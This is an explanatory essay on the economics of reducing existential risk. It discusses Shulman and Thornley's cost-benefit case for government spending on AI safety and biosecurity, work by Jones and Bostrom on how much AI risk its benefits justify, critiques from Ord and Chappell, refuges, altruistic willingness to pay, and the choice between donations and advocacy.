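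In *Existential AI risk* (2025), Judith Chevalier, another economist, compares the recommended spending with US spending on asteroid defence. She estimates that the United States spent about $3 billion and reduced the chance of losing its population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. This implies a value of roughly $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method would give. The spending is low even though 60% of Americans in a 2023 survey wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's top priority. People may not value avoiding extinction as the sum of individual lives, or they may find small probabilities hard to judge. Countries can also rely on others to pay, since a nation that makes AI safer protects everyone. Shulman and Thornley could reply that their argument concerns what governments should spend, and that governments underspend on asteroids too.

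Current spending on AI safety is uncertain. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* cites Ord's estimate that the world spent $10 million to $50 million on reducing risk from AI in 2020. The total has probably grown since, though Chevalier noted in September 2025 that US budgets for 2026 reduced spending on AI risk while maintaining asteroid defence. Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion comes to $1 billion a year, at least 20 times Ord's global figure. Jones proposes far more, 1% of GDP. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he put this at more than $310 billion a year and said the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". It is roughly equal to all AI investment in the United States in 2025, which Lashkari put at about 1% of GDP.

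### AI's benefits to people now alive

The calculation so far has included only the dangers of AI. But an analysis based on the interests of living citizens must also include how AI might benefit them, such as through higher incomes and longer lives. These benefits matter whenever a safety measure slows AI down.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers an AI that would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but might kill everyone when society first uses it. He calculates the highest one-time risk worth accepting. The answer depends on γ, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Above 1, wellbeing has an upper limit, however much people consume.

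| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Economists mostly use values above 1, and at those values even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer life can justify a larger risk because extinction would also take away years of life. In the last column, AI cuts yearly mortality from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. People who would otherwise die of cancer or heart disease have much less to lose from a gamble that might cure both.

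In Jones's model, caring more about the future makes society more cautious about AI only if AI leaves mortality unchanged. When he lowers the discount rate and AI brings both unlimited consumption and longer lives, the acceptable risk rises above 90%. Longer lives increase a utilitarian total because more people are alive at any time, and with little discounting that gain continues almost indefinitely. The result depends on adding up wellbeing across everyone who will ever live, so it doesn't apply to a calculation that counts only present citizens.

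Jones's choice is between using the AI now and never using it, although he notes that waiting for better safety could be best. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the timing a choice. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would hold their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only alternative is never to build it, launching lengthens the average life as long as:

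(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

The risk can therefore be as high as 97%. This limit depends heavily on the life expectancy of 1,400 years. If AI extended life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%. The calculation also assumes that a life 35 times as long is 35 times as good, but few people would accept a 97% risk of death for a chance at such a life.

Bostrom's later models let safety improve while people wait, and let them value distant or additional years less. Waiting has a downside because about 170,000 people die every day. The best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow. If researchers learn most once they can study the finished system, the best plan is often to develop it quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret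 or military programmes, and he says that his analysis doesn't by itself imply any particular policy. The mathematician Olle Häggström nonetheless reads it as a case for acceleration, and in *full speed ahead* he calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Paying for research and delaying AI need separate analyses, because a delay could itself lead to deaths. If AI would halve mortality, as in Jones's example, a year's delay would lower each person's chance of survival by about 0.5 percentage points. To save as many lives as it loses, the delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about the same amount. That is more than 300 times the reduction needed to justify spending $10 billion on safety measures, and five times the 0.1 percentage points that Shulman and Thornley assume for the whole package in their cautious case. The gap is smaller when measured in years of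 life, because most people who die in an ordinary year are old, and it disappears if AI does little for health.

The benefits of AI are a reason not to slow it down, but they are also a reason to pay more for safety research that doesn't slow it. The better life would be after a successful transition, the more people lose if it goes wrong. Someone who counts only living people can therefore favour both fast development and heavy spending on safety.

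In practice, the two are hard to separate. Lashkari points out that most of the measures in a leading set of proposals by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues would affect AI development itself. Jones suggested to Gilson that a tax on GPUs, the chips that run AI, could fund safety research. Such a tax would also make AI more expensive to develop, so any delay to new medicines would have to be counted along with the money raised. Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion covers governance as well as research, but their calculation includes no cost for delay.

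## What longtermists should ask of governments

Shulman and Thornley base their advice to longtermists on a comparison between a CBA-driven policy, which funds every measure that passes the cost-benefit test, and a strong longtermist policy, which acts on the premise that the non-existence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss. Their argument for campaigning for the CBA-driven policy has three premises:

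1. A strong longtermist policy would impose extreme costs on people now alive for the sake of tiny reductions in existential risk.
2. No democratic government could adopt that policy and keep it.
3. Voters would accept a CBA-driven policy, and it would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

### Overshooting

According to the best-known longtermist argument, losing so many future lives would be an overwhelming loss, so even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth almost any sacrifice today. Shulman and Thornley say this argument goes too far, because it was meant to justify more spending but would justify nearly unlimited spending.

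Shulman and Thornley give examples of what a government might do if it acted on the longtermist argument. It could pay researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies that pose even very small risks. It could build underground colonies whose residents never leave and train to restart civilization. It would fund these measures by raising taxes and cutting Social Security, medical care, parks and the arts. Very cautious regulation might also deprive people now alive of cures for diseases.

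Ord replied that many longtermist views stop well short of this. Someone can believe that people matter equally whenever they live and still think there are limits to what a government may take from some people to benefit others. Most people who think foreigners matter equally don't conclude that their government should give away most of the national income. Other people care about extinction because of the past, since they don't want to be the generation that breaks a chain of 10,000.

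Ord's proposals are also fairly modest. In *The Precipice*, he says the world spends less than 0.001% of its income on existential risks and suggests raising that at least a hundredfold, with 1% as a possible longer-term target. For the United States, the hundredfold increase would mean spending roughly $31 billion a year, less than the $40 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley's package costs. The 1% target would mean spending about $310 billion a year.

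Thornley agreed that some longtermist arguments don't call for too much spending, but said that they don't tell a government when to stop. An official needs to know how much risk a measure must remove per $1 billion to be worth funding, and a feeling of duty to past generations doesn't provide that number. Cost-benefit analysis does, which is an advantage, although governments often manage without such a number. They could set a budget of 1% of GDP, as they set budgets for defence, and fund the most effective measures it covers.

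Ord also called the comparison something of a straw man, and asked whether anyone serious wants governments to maximise the welfare of future people regardless of political feasibility. Thornley said that he and Shulman weren't arguing against anyone in particular. They wanted to reassure readers, especially policymakers, who had heard only the best-known argument and might assume that longtermists wanted to act on it without limit. That is a sensible aim, but showing that a CBA-driven policy is better than an extreme one doesn't show that it is better than a moderate one such as Ord's 1%.

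### What "democratically unacceptable" means

Shulman and Thornley call a policy democratically unacceptable if a democratic government could not adopt and maintain it. The 2023 version of the paper said there were clear moral objections to "pursuing" such policies. Richard Chappell, a philosopher at the University of Miami, objected that this would condemn anyone who campaigns for an unpopular reform. Most voters would reject a ban on factory farming today, but it would be ridiculous to say vegan activists do something wrong by arguing for one. If the activists persuade people, the policy stops being unacceptable, and if they fail, nobody implements it.

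Thornley replied that the moral objection applies to governments that impose such policies, not to citizens who argue for them. The published chapter now reads "governments implementing". Chappell wasn't sure this was right either. Voters elect representatives to use their judgement, and a government may be right to protect the climate even if most voters are too short-sighted to want to pay for it. He also noted that the definition is about what a government could sustain, which suggests a practical objection more than a moral one.

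Ord took a similar view and thought "democratically infeasible" would be a better term. People admire leaders who see what the public has not yet seen, as some did on slavery. He gave the example of a safety rule that costs $10 million and saves a tenth of a life. It fails a cost-benefit test badly, but nobody would call it undemocratic. Thornley accepted the example and said that a policy is unacceptable only if its cost exceeds what citizens are willing to pay by both a large factor and a large absolute amount.

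With that condition, the moral objection applies to very few actual proposals. It rules out halving incomes to reduce existential risk by one in a million, but it doesn't clearly rule out spending 1% of GDP, which would cost about $940 per American a year. Whether voters would accept that is an empirical question. Longtermists who want governments to spend only moderately more than cost-benefit analysis justifies therefore need a different reason not to ask for more. The best one Shulman and Thornley offer is that longtermists would gain little from the extra spending.

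### How much safety the limit gives up

Shulman and Thornley think a policy driven by cost-benefit analysis would achieve almost as much as a strong longtermist one, partly because the most promising measures against existential risk also save many lives in the near term. Longtermists give high priority to AI safety research, biosecurity and the Nucleic Acid Observatory, and all three pass the cost-benefit test by the paper's figures. Shulman and Thornley believe the measures that fail the test are much less effective at reducing existential risk.

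The priorities differ most for nuclear war, because on Ord's estimates humanity would very probably recover from one. A longtermist with a fixed budget would probably move money from nuclear measures to AI and pandemics. This would change the package little, because nuclear measures account for at most $1 billion of its $40 billion annual cost. Longtermists have another reason to prevent nuclear war, which is that it could leave survivors more vulnerable to a later catastrophe.

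The second reason is diminishing returns, because each measure reduces the benefit of the others. In Shulman and Thornley's example, an engineered pathogen must first infect more than 1,000 people, and the outbreak must then become an existential catastrophe. They suppose, purely for illustration, that each step has a 10% chance this decade. Paying biomedical researchers to work more safely halves the chance of the first step, and an observatory halves the chance of the second.

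| Measures in place | Chance of an outbreak | Chance that an outbreak becomes existential | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Safer research | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Observatory | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Both | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |

Either measure alone removes 0.5pp. If the observatory already exists, safer research removes only 0.25pp, because there is less risk left to remove.

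The example supports diminishing returns, but not the claim that a CBA-driven policy does almost as well. Suppose the observatory passes the cost-benefit test and safer research fails. A government that stops at the observatory achieves only two-thirds of the possible risk reduction (0.5 of 0.75 percentage points). Most people wouldn't call that "almost as much", and a longtermist would care a great deal about the other third. Some measures also make others more effective. For example, early detection of a new pathogen is more useful to a country that can make vaccines and protective equipment quickly.

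The cost-benefit test puts a rough limit on how much the measures it excludes could reduce risk. On the paper's cautious values, a cut of 0.1pp in the risk of a global catastrophe is worth $646 billion to Americans, so any measure that fails the test must cost more than that per 0.1pp. If the United States spent 1% of GDP on such measures for ten years, or about $3.1 trillion, it could reduce the risk by at most 0.48pp. With the central VSL and a 3% discount rate, more measures would pass, and spending the same amount on those that still fail could reduce the risk by at most 0.19pp.

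Those limits are fairly high, since Shulman and Thornley expect their whole package to remove about 0.5pp. The true figure could be far lower if the remaining measures are much worse than the ones that just fail. Shulman and Thornley think they are, but their graph of the overlap between the two policies is a sketch with provisional positions, not a plot of data.

One comparison from the discussion of the 2023 version supports Shulman and Thornley. Storing enough food to get Americans through a five-year nuclear winter might cost around $1 trillion, while preparing to scale up foods that can be produced in those conditions might cost hundreds of millions. If the cheap preparation would feed most people, the expensive stockpile adds little. International cooperation would narrow the gap further, since more measures pass a cost-benefit test when countries share the cost. Shulman and Thornley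 give the example of shifting from fossil fuels to renewable energy, which may not be worth the cost for one country alone but is worth it for a coalition.

Undercutting also complicates the CBA-driven policy itself. A measure may pass the cost-benefit test on its own but fail once others are in place, so a government can't simply fund every measure that passes on its own. Martin and Pindyck reach a similar conclusion about large projects, where each sacrifice makes the next one harder to bear. Here the problem arises even when the projects are cheap, because the earlier ones leave less risk for the later ones to remove.

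### Refuges and altruistic willingness to pay

Some measures, such as building refuges, would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. A refuge is a large, well-stocked shelter whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilization. It would save only a small fraction of people now alive, but even a small group of survivors might prevent the catastrophe from being existential. Shulman and Thornley call refuges a pure longtermist good because refuges improve humanity's long-term prospects without doing much for the present generation.

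Shulman and Thornley would justify funding refuges by counting citizens' altruistic willingness to pay (AWTP), the amount people would pay to uphold their moral commitments. The idea comes from the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who argued in 2017 that people are worse off when a policy violates their commitments, such as those to nature, animals or future generations. They said the best measure of that loss is what people would pay to prevent it, and that regulators should include this amount in cost-benefit analysis.

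American agencies have previously considered what people would pay for benefits they may not receive themselves. When the Department of Justice set rules on wheelchair access to buildings, it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to provide access for those who do, and noted that even pennies per person would justify the rule. It also supported a prison regulation with an estimate of what Americans would pay to prevent rape. In 1989 a federal appeals court struck down an Interior Department method for measuring damage because it left out the value people place on wilderness they never expect to visit.

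One objection is that counting altruism inflates the benefits. If I care about my neighbour, I care about her taxes as well as her safety, and an analysis that counts only my concern for her safety will lead both of us to pay too much. Shulman and Thornley reply that future generations won't pay for the refuges, so the analysis ignores no cost to them. That holds as long as the government doesn't borrow the money. Another objection is that charities should look after people's moral commitments. Shulman and Thornley answer that many people will contribute only if others do too, and a government can guarantee that others will.

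If 330 million Americans would each pay $5 a year for pure longtermist goods, the government should spend up to $1.65 billion a year on them, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough to build extensive refuges. Over a decade, that would come to $16.5 billion, more than the package's entire budget for AI.

The $5 is an illustration, not an estimate. The evidence that people might pay it comes mainly from surveys about moral judgements. Schubert, Caviola and Faber asked people whether human extinction would be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone. Only 23% said yes at first, but 50% did when prompted to consider long-term consequences, and 77% did when asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. These answers suggest that arguments about the future can change minds, but they don't show that anyone would pay more tax as a result.

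Longtermists can legitimately raise the limit by persuading citizens to increase their AWTP, and they may argue for their view as hard as they like. If citizens become willing to pay $50 each instead of $5, the government should spend ten times as much.

### The commitment

Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should, as far as they can, bind themselves to asking governments only for measures justified by cost-benefit analysis plus citizens' altruistic willingness to pay. This is partly out of respect for what their fellow citizens want. They reject accepting the limit in public as a tactic while lobbying officials in private for more. They also reject asking openly for more once governments have funded every measure that passes the test.

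They also have a strategic reason. Few people have a personal incentive to campaign against catastrophes, because the campaigner does the work and everyone shares the benefit. Longtermists are willing to campaign anyway, which would benefit both present and future generations. But other citizens may shut longtermists out of politics altogether if they suspect that longtermists would use any power to impose sacrifices.

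Shulman and Thornley compare this to a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveller stranded in the desert promises to pay a driver once they reach town. If the driver can tell that the traveller would break the promise, the driver will leave him there, so the traveller does better if he is someone who would keep it. Longtermists likewise do better if they would keep to the limit even when they had the power to exceed it.

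The comparison also shows why the commitment is difficult. Parfit's driver can see what the traveller is like, but voters can't observe private lobbying, and no one can promise on behalf of every longtermist. Someone who believes the remaining risk threatens trillions of future lives has a strong reason to break the promise. Shulman and Thornley suggest building a reputation for cooperation and writing the spending criterion into executive orders and law. A statute would be more reassuring than an executive order, since a new president can undo an order quickly, as happened with the revised discount rates.

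### Would governments adopt it?

A CBA-driven policy would be a bigger change than Shulman and Thornley suggest when they say it would only extend a standard procedure into an area where governments have underused it. The executive orders they cite apply to major regulations, and courts can strike down a rule whose costs greatly exceed its benefits. These requirements mostly stop agencies from doing things that fail a cost-benefit test, without obliging anyone to do everything that passes. Most of the package is spending, which Congress decides without any comparable requirement.

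Congress's record after COVID-19 is not encouraging. The PREVENT Pandemics Act of 2022 included only about $2 billion in new spending to prevent future pandemics. President Biden's Build Back Better bill originally included another $2.7 billion, but Congress dropped it before passing the bill as the Inflation Reduction Act. The biosecurity part of Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about $30 billion a year. If a pandemic that cost the country an estimated $16 trillion didn't persuade Congress to spend that much, a favourable cost-benefit analysis probably won't on its own.

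Ord doubted that CBA would persuade many politicians or voters. It can influence civil servants who have to apply cost-effectiveness tests to routine decisions, but many of the people who would benefit find the method boring or even repellent. He thought concern for future generations could be more motivating. Thornley replied that CBA plus AWTP is a criterion for choosing which measures to fund, and campaigners can use whatever arguments help get them funded, including longtermist ones. Ord said this made their positions fairly close.

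Passing a cost-benefit test may not be enough for officials either. A contributor to *Future Proof*, a British report that Shulman and Thornley draw on for nuclear policy, had spent years making this kind of case to the UK government. Based on that experience, the contributor thought a benefit-cost ratio of 3 was a more reasonable minimum than 1, because policies have overheads and governments often make even good projects go wrong. The cautious ratio of 1.6 is below 3, but a 0.5pp cut in risk would raise the ratio well above it.

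Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson looked at why governments leave catastrophes out of national risk assessments when ordinary cost-effectiveness methods would rank them highly. Officials may not know about the risks or may think nothing can be done about them. They may also neglect the risks on purpose, because the probability is low or the politics are awkward, or they may regard them as a problem for the world rather than for one country. Boyd and Wilson recommend more consultation with experts and the public, in which people could change assumptions such as the discount rate and see how the ranking of risks changes.

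The United States has taken a step in this direction. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 proposed a committee of federal agencies on these risks and an assessment for Congress with expert estimates and recommendations. Shulman and Thornley describe it as awaiting a Senate vote, but Congress passed a version of it in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill. The research organisation RAND published the resulting assessment in 2024. An assessment makes the risks harder to overlook, but the law doesn't commit Congress to pay for measures against them.

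### What donors should do

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, pointed out that the paper covers which policies governments should adopt but not where an individual who wants to help everyone equally should give money or work, two questions that people often confuse. Even if the package is a good use of taxes, a donor who counts only people now alive might save more of them by paying for malaria bednets. Todd thought effective altruists had invited criticism by not separating the two questions, since outsiders read advice to donors as a plan for governments.

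The paper's figures support his point. A 0.1pp cut in the risk of an event that kills 5 billion people saves 5 million lives worldwide in expectation. At $400 billion, that is $80,000 per life, or $16,000 if the cut is 0.5pp. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that its top charities can save a life for around $5,000. A government that values each citizen's life at $7 million can easily justify the package, but a donor who cares as much about a child in Malawi as about a fellow citizen would save more lives per dollar by giving to the charities.

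AI safety could compare more favourably. To save lives at $5,000 each, the $10 billion for AI would have to cut the decade's risk by 0.04 percentage points, or about 4% of the risk implied by Ord's estimate. That is about 26 times the cut needed to justify the spending to American taxpayers. But donors can choose projects that are better than average, and the first few million dollars may achieve much more than the last.

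Donors can also pay for advocacy. If a $10 million campaign raised the chance that Congress funds the package by one in 1,000, it would save 5,000 lives in expectation, at $2,000 of the donor's money per life. This calculation leaves out the $400 billion that taxpayers would spend, although on the paper's figures the added safety would be worth more than that to them. It also depends on how much a campaign can influence Congress, which is as hard to estimate as the risks.
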